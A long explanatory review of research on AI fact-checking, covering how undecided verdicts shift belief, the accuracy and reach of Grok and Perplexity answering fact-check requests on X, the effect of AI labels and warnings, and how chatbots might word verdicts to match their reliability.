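**The wording** is the only one of the four that any of these experiments tested. Park and colleagues randomly assigned different undecided messages to the same claims, and the message affected belief. But each message had its own chart, so the words alone may not have caused the difference. Neither AI experiment compared one undecided wording with another.

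Some of ChatGPT's replies suggested that the claim could be true. Its reply about Taco Bell began "It is possible that", and its reply about the Black Trump supporters described the condemnation that would follow if the story were true. "Lack of Evidence" gives a claim no such support. But ten of ChatGPT's 13 undecided replies to true headlines also began with "It is possible that", usually followed by a close paraphrase of the headline, and belief in those headlines barely changed. The phrase may increase belief only in stories that readers would otherwise dismiss. Testing this would require showing the same undecided reply with and without the phrase, which none of the three experiments did.

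An undecided verdict might pull readers towards the middle from whatever they believed beforehand, lowering belief among believers and raising it among doubters. This would explain why belief rose for two far-fetched stories, but it fits the other results badly. Most of Park and colleagues' participants started out doubtful, so a pull towards the middle should have raised average belief, but "Lack of Evidence" lowered it. In He and colleagues' second study, people initially trusted false headlines less than true ones, but trust then fell for the false headlines and rose slightly for the true ones.

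A direct test would compare believers and doubters who saw the same undecided verdict. Park and colleagues published that comparison for "Mixed Evidence" but not for "Lack of Evidence". DeVerna and colleagues found that people who could choose whether to open ChatGPT's reply were less likely to believe true headlines unfavourable to their party when ChatGPT's verdict was undecided. The same was true of those who had not opened the reply, so the reply cannot explain the result.

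People may have interpreted undecided verdicts in light of the verdicts on other claims. ChatGPT rejected most of the false headlines, so 13 of the 15 it was undecided about were true. Someone who noticed that it usually rejected absurd stories could reasonably have taken an undecided reply as a good sign. The chatbots in He and colleagues' study usually confirmed true headlines, so "Unverifiable" may have looked like a failure to confirm. The researchers cite earlier evidence of an "implied truth effect", in which people take false content to be true because it has no warning label. None of these experiments tested whether undecided verdicts have a similar effect. If they do, belief in the 13 true headlines should also have risen, but it hardly did.

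On TikTok, an undecided label is the most severe one that viewers see, because the company's policy is to remove videos that fact-checkers confirm to be false. In 2021, TikTok began putting a banner on videos whose fact-checks were inconclusive. Anyone who tried to share one saw a reminder that the content was unverified and had to choose "cancel" or "share anyway". In a test, viewers shared these videos at a 24% lower rate and likes fell by 7%, according to Hernandez, a product manager at TikTok.

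These figures measure actual behavior rather than stated intentions. But the extra step could have reduced sharing regardless of the label's wording. The reminder appeared only when people tried to share, so the smaller fall in likes may better reflect the effect of the banner alone. TikTok did not report how many of the videos turned out to be true.

### Three meanings of one label

A fact-checker may call a claim "unverifiable" because it found no evidence, because the evidence conflicts, or because nobody can know the answer yet. The table gives an example of each for the invented headline "State to end free school lunches in September".

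| Meaning | Reply | What a reader should infer |
|---|---|---|
| The system did not find evidence | "I found no report of this in four local newspapers. I could not open the state budget." | The lack of news coverage counts somewhat against the claim, but the budget could settle it. |
| The evidence conflicts | "The governor said on Monday that the lunches will end in September. The state budget pays for them until next June." | One source may be wrong or out of date. Find out which is newer and who has the power to decide. |
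| Nobody can yet know | "Lawmakers will vote on the lunches on August 20. Until then, nobody can know whether they will end." | More searching will not settle the question. Wait for the vote, and do not repeat the headline as fact. |

A parent who saw only the label "Unverifiable" would not know whether to open the budget, compare two sources or wait until August 20. They might also reject the story, thinking a search had failed, when the chatbot just could not open a file.

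The last reply also shows that the headline "State to end free school lunches" is wrong before the vote, even if the lunches do end in September, because it presents the decision as already made. A fact-checker could therefore reject the headline as written and remain undecided about whether the lunches will end.

Whether a claim counts as unverifiable also depends on which sources the fact-checker uses. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), participants used an AI tool to check articles based on data. The researchers defined a claim as unverifiable if the dataset alone could neither prove nor disprove it, even if another source might. The tool gave an "unverifiable" verdict only once across 79 claims, and never on the one claim the researchers had classified as unverifiable. Participants labeled that claim correctly in three of five verdicts. Because this comparison relies on a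 single claim, it is better treated as an example than as a measure of accuracy.

A larger test also suggests that AI systems struggle with these categories. AVeriTeC is a collection of real claims from fact-checking organisations, with four possible verdicts that include "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence". *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on either of these two verdicts. An earlier baseline system almost never identified conflicting evidence correctly, even when given the evidence that human annotators had collected. Newer models may do better, but replacing "Unverifiable" with three separate labels would help readers only if the system could choose the right one.

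### What readers want to know

People generally prefer more detail than a one-word label gives. In *More Than Just Warnings*, Tang, Rohles and colleagues (2025) showed 537 US participants one health post each, with an assessment by a simulated AI assistant. Some saw "true" or "false", while others saw a pie chart and a sentence such as "The system predicts a 70% probability that the claim in this post is true". The percentages led to more nuanced opinions, made people feel better informed and increased their interest in using such a system.

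The researchers drew the percentages at random from 60% to 95% for true posts and from 5% to 40% for false ones, so the assistant always leaned towards the correct answer and never gave an undecided verdict. The paper describes the pie chart as showing the proportion of evidence on each side, but the sentence beside it gave a probability, which is a different quantity. If six weak studies support a claim and four strong ones contradict it, 60% of the studies are in favour, but the claim is probably false.

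Tang and colleagues also varied the reasons. People read either about the post's content, such as whether its claims matched scientific databases, or about its context, such as the reputation of the source and the number of likes. People felt better informed by reasons about the content, but the type of reason made no significant difference to their trust in the assistant or to how far they changed their ratings. An undecided verdict that explains the evidence may therefore satisfy readers more without changing its effect on their beliefs.

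Earlier research that Tang and colleagues cite found that people consider "false" labels condescending and opaque. Platforms often put these labels on posts about which the evidence conflicts, and this makes people question the labels. Professional fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) valued one-word verdicts because readers understand them instantly, but warned that such verdicts can hide nuance. Some organisations, including Full Fact, publish verdicts of a sentence or more instead. In one fact-checker's opinion, these descriptive verdicts might have stronger long-term effects on readers.

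Participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues complained that evidence without named sources was hard to trust. Some guessed a source's reliability from its format and language, and most often from whether it used statistics. In an undecided reply, a few figures from an unnamed source could make one side of the conflicting evidence look stronger than it is.

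## Grok and other fact-checkers that readers know to be AI

On X, people can ask Grok or Perplexity to check a post, and they know the answer comes from AI. Users made more than 1.5 million such requests in English between February and September 2025. Grok's verdicts matched those of professional fact-checkers less than 60% of the time, which is almost as often as the professionals matched each other. In experiments, telling readers that a fact-check comes from AI often makes little difference to its effect. The exceptions may depend on whether readers see the AI as more or less neutral than the human alternative.

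### Asking Grok under a post

A parent who sees a post about the end of free school lunches can reply "@grok is this true?", and Grok, xAI's chatbot, may answer publicly under the question. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found a median wait of 59 seconds in January and February 2026. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues) found that Grok replied to about 62% of the posts that mentioned it between August and November 2025.

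Few people other than the person asking see Grok's reply. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges from the feature's first months, March to May 2025, and found that half of Grok's replies had 44 views or fewer. In Mei and colleagues' sample, the median was 20 views after two days, compared with 39,304 for the posts that started the conversations. Requests also tend to come late. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the median request to verify a post came six hours after the post appeared. A correct reply therefore does little for the many people who have already read the post, and a wrong one mainly misleads the person who asked.

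Requests to check a claim made up 17.8% of the exchanges in the first of these samples and 21.7% in the second. They were more common deep in a conversation, where people were often arguing. Mei and colleagues call one of Grok's roles "truth arbiter", because users ask it to settle disputes about claims. Other users wanted Grok to support a view they already held. Wack and Warren had a language model classify 47,899 requests, and it marked about a quarter as rhetorical or as containing no question. Participants in an experiment have less at stake, so they may accept an unwelcome verdict more readily than people who use Grok to try to win an argument.

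Most of Grok's replies give readers no specific source to check. In Wack and Warren's main sample, 30.4% named a source or included a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence. The verdict can also be hard to identify. Two people who sorted 100 replies into true, false, mixed and declined agreed on 84%. *Althea* (2026) describes a Perplexity answer that opened by calling a claim about a house sale "mostly true with some clarification" and ended by calling the claim's central point false.

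### What 58% agreement says about error

The February 2026 version of *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity. The September version, titled *Fact-checking using AI*, counted 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren. Grok's users leaned Republican and Perplexity's leaned Democratic, but people from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans. Both chatbots also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often, as professional fact-checkers and groups of ordinary people had done in earlier research.

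To measure accuracy, the researchers hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok-3, the model they tested, gave the same verdict as a fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Grok wasn't necessarily wrong in the other 42.1% of comparisons, because a disagreement doesn't show which side is wrong, and the professionals disagreed with each other nearly as often.

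But the similar figures don't show that Grok was as reliable as a professional either. Suppose three fact-checkers rate 100 posts. They agree unanimously on 40 and split two to one on the other 60, so any two of them agree on 60% of the posts on average. Now compare two chatbots:

- Chatbot A gives the unanimous rating on all 40 clear posts. On the split posts, it sides with the majority 27 times and gives a rating that nobody chose 33 times.
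- Chatbot B sides with the majority on all 60 split posts, but contradicts the unanimous rating on 22 of the 40 clear ones.

Chatbots A and B both agree with a randomly chosen fact-checker 58% of the time, but A makes no mistakes on the clear posts and B gets more than half of them wrong. Readers would need to know how often Grok contradicted all three fact-checkers at once to tell which chatbot it resembles.

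The chatbots Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated. On 13.6%, one called the post true and the other called it false. On the remaining third, they disagreed less sharply, such as when one rated a post true and the other gave it an intermediate rating.

The February version reported a less favourable result from 100 posts. The Grok account on X agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's account 57.7%, both significantly below the 64.0% agreement among the fact-checkers. Grok models accessed through a programming interface did better than the account on X. Any figure for Grok therefore depends on which Grok account or model the researchers tested, and with only 100 or 188 posts, chance could easily move it by several percentage points.

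All these figures look much worse than the 80% to 91% accuracy of the chatbots in He and colleagues' study, but that study used headlines for which the right answer was seldom in dispute. Even professionals often disagreed about the posts from X.

### Effects on belief

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 people in the United States. Fact-checks by the chatbots changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Differences between the studies in claims, participants and scales could hide a real gap between AI and professional fact-checks.

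When participants learned which chatbot had written the fact-check, their response depended on their party for Grok but not for Perplexity. A study by He and colleagues found that political distance had little effect with chatbots they had built to lean left or right. Those chatbots had no public reputation, whereas people may already have an opinion of Grok.

Everyone on X can see which chatbot wrote a reply, so the version of the experiment that named Grok is closer to real use. But people who ask Grok have chosen to use it, so the party difference may matter most for people who come across its answer to someone else's question.

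### Confirming that a post is true

If Grok's verdicts are right, about half of the posts that people question are true. Wack and Warren looked at 19,042 posts that Grok had called either true or false, and it had called 51.4% of them true. They compared this with the output of professional fact-checkers and of Community Notes, the system on X in which users write notes about posts and other users rate the notes.

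| Fact-checks | Share that confirm a claim or post |
|---|---:|
| Grok's true or false verdicts | 51.4% |
| Community Notes written on the questioned posts | 27.3% |
| Community Notes displayed on those posts | 0% |
| Verdicts from 39 professional organisations | 8.0% |

The figure is zero because X has a rule against displaying notes that say a post is not misleading. Contributors wrote 2,981 of these notes on the questioned posts, and raters marked them "helpful" more often than notes that criticised a post (60.6% against 50.0%).

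Professional fact-checkers mostly choose false claims to check. One exception in the data is Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, and 73.7% of its verdicts were "true". The low share of "true" verdicts elsewhere therefore seems to reflect which claims fact-checkers select, not a lack of true claims that people doubt.

Grok could fill a gap by confirming true posts. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, almost all the benefit of human fact-checks came from confirming true headlines. But a chatbot that gets many questions about true posts also has many chances to call a true post false.

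Wack and Warren give a rough idea of how often Grok's verdicts may be wrong. They had a Perplexity model judge 600 of the requests again. Among those it could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity was right every time they disagreed, then out of every 100 posts that Grok called true or false, Grok rejected about ten true posts and endorsed about eight false ones.

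The real numbers could be lower, because Perplexity makes mistakes too, or higher, because this method misses any error that both chatbots make. NewsGuard found such an error during the Israel–Iran conflict of June 2025, when the Grok and Perplexity accounts on X both confirmed a false claim that China had sent military cargo planes to Iran. Perplexity's reply began "Multiple credible reports confirm".

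### Does Grok replace Community Notes?

Grok is much faster than Community Notes. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the first note that raters found helpful came a median of 21 hours after the post. By then, users had already asked Grok about 85.7% of the posts that received such a note. Most posts that users ask Grok about never get a displayed note. In Wack and Warren's later sample, 3.3% had one, and Grok gave about 30 answers for every post with a displayed note.

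The two systems reach different people, however. A displayed note is visible under the post to everyone who sees the post afterward, while Grok's reply is further down in the conversation. If people stopped writing notes because Grok had already answered them, other readers would lose a correction they might have seen.

Indicator reports that Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found fewer Community Notes requests, contributors, notes and ratings in the three months after Grok's launch on X than expected from the earlier trend. The comparison assumes that this trend would have continued, so another change at the same time could also explain the difference. Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between the number of times people asked Grok about a post and the post's chance of getting a helpful note. That result compares posts with each other, so it can't rule out a decline across the platform.

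### Errors on pictures and video

In Full Fact's tests of chatbots, published in August 2026, 32 of the 39 major errors involved pictures or video. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a window on a Ryanair plane as real, and ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for real footage of Israel's missile defences. Six of the errors came after Full Fact had published its article on the claim. Gemini 3.1 Pro still described real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

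Questions about whether a picture or video was authentic made up only 5% of the answered requests in Wack and Warren's study. The true share is probably higher, because they searched for phrases such as "is this true" but not for "is this real". Such questions may also be more common in wartime. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers.

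In most of the errors Full Fact found, a chatbot accepted a false claim. Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, so the chatbots had few chances to make the second kind of mistake, rejecting a true one. On X, a chatbot could make the second mistake on about half of the posts people ask about, so a test based on fact-checkers' articles can miss much of the harm.

### When naming AI makes a difference

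DeVerna and colleagues could not tell how much naming ChatGPT mattered, but other researchers have varied the stated source of a fact-check. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* reports three experiments with 3,978 people, in which Chae and Tewksbury attributed fact-checks either to humans or to a process involving AI. The AI had supposedly written the fact-check or retrieved one written by a human. The fact-checks still improved discernment when people were told AI was involved, even among those with no positive view of AI beforehand.

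*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) also found that arguments about four policy proposals were about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by AI, labeled as written by a human, or not labeled. This is weaker evidence about fact-checks, because a policy argument does not give a verdict on a claim.

Fact-checks can have more effect when readers know they come from AI, if those readers distrust the alternative. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, Hegemann (2025) showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated social media feed. The posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false, and some carried a label from AI, independent fact-checkers or Community Notes. Overall, the labels reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5%. The AI label reduced it most,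 while the label from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect.

Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased. Chae and Tewksbury provide some support for this. In some of their comparisons, Republicans perceived less political bias in a fact-check when they knew that AI was involved. But Hegemann measured engagement, not belief, and counted any reaction, repost or comment, including any comment that disputed the post.

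Two other experiments suggest the opposite political pattern. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) summarises this research by Shan, Wattal and Thatcher with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and paid more attention to the news source's reputation.

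The news in these experiments dated from 2020 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and views of AI may have changed since. Hegemann cites a 2020 study in which AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information. The outcomes also differed. In addition, 370 people is a small sample for comparing political groups across several kinds of fact-check.

### A case where the AI label weakened the effect

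Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that people were harder to persuade when they knew they were talking to AI. Participants discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot. The researchers told some participants that it was AI and others that it was a person, such as a journalist, but gave the chatbot the same instructions in both groups. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points among participants who were told it was AI and about 13 among those who were told it was a person.

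This difference may be overstated. The researchers excluded 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that they had talked to a person. Judging by the published test statistics, that was about a third of the group. Those who remained were similar in age, education and initial belief, but they may have been more trusting in general. If none of the 87 had changed their minds at all, the average fall for the whole group would have been about 9 points, only slightly more than with the AI label.

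An earlier study by Boissin and colleagues used nearly the same method with conspiracy theories of all kinds and found no meaningful difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more wary of AI on health and that attitudes towards chatbots have become more cautious over time, but their experiment did not test either explanation.

Perceived neutrality could explain why these results differ from those on Republicans. Ballot and colleagues' participants saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and people who saw their partner as more neutral changed their minds more. Hegemann's Republicans may have seen AI as more neutral than professional fact-checkers. If so, readers would find AI more persuasive than a human source they consider partisan, but less persuasive than one they consider fair. An experiment could test this by comparing the same AI label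 with a trusted and a distrusted human source.

The AI's country of origin can matter as well. Chua and Han (2026), in *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, showed 139 people in Singapore a false news post, then showed it again with a label from either a "U.S.-based" or a "China-based" AI model. The country made a difference of about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while average belief in the post fell by 2.8 points after the label appeared. The verdict therefore seems to have mattered far more than the country, although the study had no control group.

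### AI warnings on wrong verdicts

Labels that identify AI content often include a warning, which ought to help when the AI is wrong. 闫 and 谭 (2026) tested whether it does in *当 AI 事实检查出错时* ("When AI fact-checks go wrong"), a study of 450 internet users in China. Each person judged four health stories before and after reading a fact-check by the chatbot DeepSeek. Two of the fact-checks were right and two were deliberately wrong.

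Participants followed the verdicts whether they were right or wrong. Their accuracy rose from 49.8% to 82.3% after correct fact-checks and fell from 51.8% to 20.8% after incorrect ones. At these rates, the fact-checks would improve accuracy on average if more than about 49% of them were correct.

Every fact-check carried a warning that AI had generated it. The researchers randomly varied the warning's prominence and advice. It appeared either in highlighted text after the answer or in grey at the bottom of the page. It either told readers only to check the content carefully or also advised them to compare other sources and beware of AI errors and bias. The table shows how each change affected ratings of the story's accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 10. Where the paper gives no separate estimate, the figure is a sum of its regression coefficients.

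| Story | AI verdict | Highlighted instead of grey | Detailed instead of general |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| True | True | +0.05 | +0.18 |
| True | False | −0.58 | −0.46 |
| False | False | −0.14 | −0.39 |
| False | True | +0.12 | +0.05 |

The three largest changes are statistically significant. When the AI wrongly rejected a true story, a more noticeable or more detailed warning made people believe the story even less, which worsened the tainted truth effect. The warnings did not protect people when the AI endorsed a false story, but the detailed warning helped people reject the false story that the AI had correctly called false.

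闫 and 谭 suggest that a clear warning makes an AI tool look professional, which makes its verdict more persuasive. Readers may also have taken the advice to be careful as a warning about the story itself, which the AI had just called false. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also can't show whether a warning is better or worse than none, since nobody saw a fact-check without one.

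Each row of the table also represents only one story, so something peculiar to the true story that the AI rejected could explain why the warnings backfired there. Ratings fell by an average of 2.27 points after a "false" verdict, about four times the largest effect of any change to the warning.

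## Matching the wording of a verdict to its reliability

Wording can help readers tell reliable verdicts from doubtful ones only if it changes with the verdict's reliability. A warning that appears on every fact-check, like those that 闫 and 谭 tested, cannot do this. For wording to help, the system must estimate how likely each verdict is to be right, and readers must take its words to mean roughly that probability.

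A chatbot can misjudge how reliable its verdict is, or judge it correctly and still be misunderstood. Suppose it calls a headline about free school lunches false after finding one old article, and verdicts with this little support are right 70% of the time. If the chatbot puts its reliability at 97%, it will write "I'm certain this is false", and a parent who understands the words perfectly will be too confident. Clearer wording would not help, because the estimate itself is wrong. If the chatbot puts its reliability at 70% and writes "I believe this is false", a parent who reads "I believe" as mere politeness will also be too confident, even though the estimate is correct.

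### What models know and what readers think they know

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured both steps in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). In the main experiments, 301 people in the United States each read a language model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

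Participants never saw the model's confidence. The researchers calculated it from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers or, for trivia, to the word "true" when they asked it whether its answer was true. They then compared the model's confidence with the participants' on two measures, calibration error and discrimination. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 50%.

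| Measure | Whose confidence | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calibration error (points) | Model's | 10.4 | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| | Readers', ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| | Readers', matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
| Discrimination | Model's | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| | Readers', ordinary explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | Readers', matched wording | 69% | 65% | 69% |

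With ordinary explanations, readers were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities contained much more information about which answers were right than their explanations did.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each response opened with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and included a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. Readers' confidence followed the opening phrase, but it also rose with length. The extra words did not help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and the confidence phrase. A chatbot that adds a long explanation to a doubtful verdict may therefore undo some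 of the effect of its hedge.

The results for matched wording come from a simulation. The researchers showed participants each phrase with answers of every confidence level, then kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, a match meant "not sure" up to 65% confidence, "somewhat sure" up to 75% and "sure" above that. They chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on these same ratings, which makes the method look better than it is. But averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 20 points and discrimination was 65%, still better than with ordinary explanations. Participants had also seen many mismatched phrases, and people who saw only matched ones might learn to use them better.

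The researchers asked the models to explain why they were unsure, so the content of the explanations changed along with the phrase. In one case, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts stuck together after a collision have the same velocity, but its short "not sure" explanation argued against this and ended by endorsing a different answer. A model asked to explain its doubts may make up bad reasons for them.

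Matched wording did not help participants answer the exam questions themselves. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model. They could recognise a doubtful answer but had nothing better to replace it with. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people could search the internet, and first-person hedges did improve their final answers. A hedge on a fact-check is probably more useful if the reader can open the evidence.

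### Estimating the chance of being right

Internal probabilities worked fairly well for exam questions, but they can be badly miscalibrated on other tasks. In the puzzle task of *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, they implied 97% confidence on average, although the model was right only 53% of the time. Asking the model separately how likely each puzzle piece was to be the right one reduced the calibration error from 44 points to 15.

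Asking a model for its confidence doesn't always work either. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence rose with accuracy, especially in models that reason before answering, but did not change enough with the difficulty of the task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify a young author. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when it was wrong. Confidence varied mainly by model, so a high number depended more on which chatbot was asked than on whether its answer was right.

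*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested models on material closer to a fact-check, asking them to estimate how much confidence the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had assigned to its own statements. Most models overestimated it, particularly for statements the panel had rated "low" or "medium", where a fact-checker most needs to hedge.

Part of the problem may be that models favour their own answers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), some wrong answers received confidence close to zero when they appeared to come from the user, but up to 60% when they appeared to come from the model. A fact-checking system might therefore get a better estimate of how reliable its draft verdict is by presenting the verdict to the model as someone else's.

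### Training models to express doubt

Developers can also train models to state their confidence more accurately, as Band, Li and colleagues (2024) did in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They first had Llama 2 7B, a small model, write many paragraphs on the same topic. A second model merged these into one paragraph, stating more or less confidence in each claim depending on how often it had appeared. They trained Llama to write such paragraphs directly, then rewarded it for its effect on readers.

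Next, a program standing in for a human reader used each paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. Llama's reward was the logarithm of the probability that this simulated reader gave to the correct answer. Such a reward favours honest confidence. If a claim is right 70% of the time, a paragraph that leads readers to believe it with 70% confidence earns an average of

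0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.61,

while one that leads them to 97% confidence earns

0.7 ln 0.97 + 0.3 ln 0.03 ≈ −1.07.

Extra confidence gains less reward in total than the occasional confident error loses. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses a similar reward.

Band and colleagues then tested the model on human readers. People who read its text made better-calibrated predictions than people who read text from a model trained only for accuracy, and their predictions were at least about as accurate. However, the researchers had told readers to ignore what they already knew, which people checking a political headline would not do.

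The trained model also tended to make vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. In a short biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, it was "certain" only that he had a profound impact on Formula 1. A fact-checker cannot make the headline it is checking vaguer, but it could give vaguer reasons for its verdict. The model was also unsure whether Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland, when he was born in South Africa, so an honest expression of doubt can still direct readers to the wrong alternatives.

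More recent methods separate the estimate from the wording. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to attach a confidence score to each sentence. The main reward depended on whether the score matched how consistently the model made the same claim when asked repeatedly. A second model then turned the scores into hedges, so developers can change the style without retraining. When human raters compared the wording with the best alternative method's on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness, they preferred it 96% of the time on average. They judged the prose, so the result does not show that readers' beliefs became more accurate.

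Consistency is also an imperfect guide to truth, because a chatbot that misreads an article the same way every time will repeat the same wrong verdict. Partly for this reason, Liu and colleagues also included accuracy in the reward.

Hedges need testing on people. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) treat a phrase such as "probably" as a range of probabilities, because readers interpret it differently. Their system corrects the model's confidence using answers already known to be right or wrong, then picks phrases whose range fits the corrected figure. But the interpretations came from other language models, not people. Research cited in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that prior beliefs about a statement distort the interpretation of such phrases much more in models than in people, which makes models a doubtful substitute. *Teaching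 Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) avoids this problem by choosing hedges according to average human interpretations of 35 phrases.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* also reports that people interpret five expressions consistently enough for a standard scale: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The meanings of terms on finer scales are harder to guess. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has a ten-step scale for models to classify their own confidence, on which "likely" means 60% to 70% and "very good chance" means 70% to 80%. A reader who had not seen the scale might easily put the two phrases in the opposite order.

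### When a hedge is worth its cost

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 verdicts, 70 of a kind that is right 97% of the time and 30 of a kind that is right 70% of the time. On average, 88.9 verdicts are right and 11.1 are wrong, and nine of the wrong ones are in the less reliable group.

In the trivia game by Zhou and colleagues, people relied on 96% of answers that began with "I am certain" and 52% of those that began with "I'm pretty sure". The table applies these rates to the 100 verdicts.

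| Wording | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Certain" on all 100 | 85.3 | 10.7 |
| "Pretty sure" on the 30 weaker verdicts | 76.1 | 6.7 |
| "Pretty sure" on 30 verdicts chosen at random | 73.6 | 9.2 |
| No verdict on the 30 weaker claims | 65.2 | 2.0 |

When the chatbot hedges the weaker group, readers accept about four fewer wrong verdicts, but they also reject about nine additional correct ones. If the chatbot cannot tell which verdicts are weak and hedges 30 at random, readers accept only 1.5 fewer wrong verdicts and reject nearly 12 additional correct ones. The value of hedging therefore depends heavily on how well the chatbot can estimate which verdicts are weak.

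Whether four errors are worth nine correct verdicts depends on the stakes. Let *B* be the benefit of accepting a right verdict and *C* the cost of accepting a wrong one, both compared with not accepting it. For a verdict with probability *p* of being right, lower acceptance is worthwhile if

(1 − *p*)*C* > *pB*, which means *C*/*B* > *p*/(1 − *p*).

When 70% of verdicts are right, they do more harm than good overall only if a wrong verdict does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. At 97%, that threshold rises to about 32 times.

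If gains and losses were one point each, as in Zhou and colleagues' game, the hedges would lower the average score from 74.7 to 69.4. But a parent who accepts a wrong "false" verdict on the school lunch headline may send a child to school with no food in September, while one who doubts a correct "false" may pack a lunch the child doesn't need. Most parents would probably consider the first mistake more than 2.3 times as bad as the second.

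Hedging is also a better trade if readers check the hedged verdicts. In the example, hedges stop readers from accepting 13.2 verdicts they would otherwise have accepted. If readers looked up all of these, at five minutes each, and always found the right answer, they would spend about 17 minutes for each error avoided and lose no correct verdicts.

In a full fact-check, a hedge would probably affect whether readers accept a verdict less than it affected acceptance in the trivia game. That would shrink both the gain and the loss, but the 2.3 threshold would stay the same as long as readers were equally likely to accept right and wrong verdicts in the weaker group.

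### Would hedges weaken correct debunking?

A common objection to hedging is that it makes accurate fact-checks less persuasive. Wu and colleagues' experiment supports this: when the AI was always right, hedged responses shifted people's beliefs by about a third less than plain ones. This is a good argument against hedging every verdict. If the chatbot in the example hedged its 70 stronger verdicts too, readers would reject about 32 correct verdicts for each error they avoided.

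The argument is much weaker against hedges matched to reliability, because a false story that several independent sources contradict can still get a firm "This is false". Reserving firm wording for such cases may also keep it useful, because players in Zhou and colleagues' game made worse decisions long after seeing a few confident mistakes. No experiment appears to have tested matched hedges on real false headlines and measured how much they weaken debunking, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

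### Why a standard disclaimer is a poor substitute

Many AI products show the same notice under every answer, such as a reminder that AI can make mistakes. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) tested disclaimers with 52 people on financial, medical and AI-generated content. Participants generally trusted the content despite the disclaimers, which many seemed to overlook. Some took the disclaimer on AI content as a sign that the system was honest and aware of its limits, and trusted it more. The study is small and exploratory, but DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that a general notice about AI bias made no detectable difference.

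Even if people heeded a disclaimer, it would lower acceptance of all 100 verdicts in the example by the same proportion, including the 88.9 that are right. Readers would reject eight correct verdicts for each wrong one. A larger or more alarming notice cannot improve that ratio, because it contains no information about the verdict above it.

### Hedges, percentages, reasons and withheld verdicts

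A chatbot that is 70% sure the school lunch headline is false could express its doubt in several ways.

| Form | Reply | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal hedge | "This is probably false." | Readers differ on what "probably" means. |
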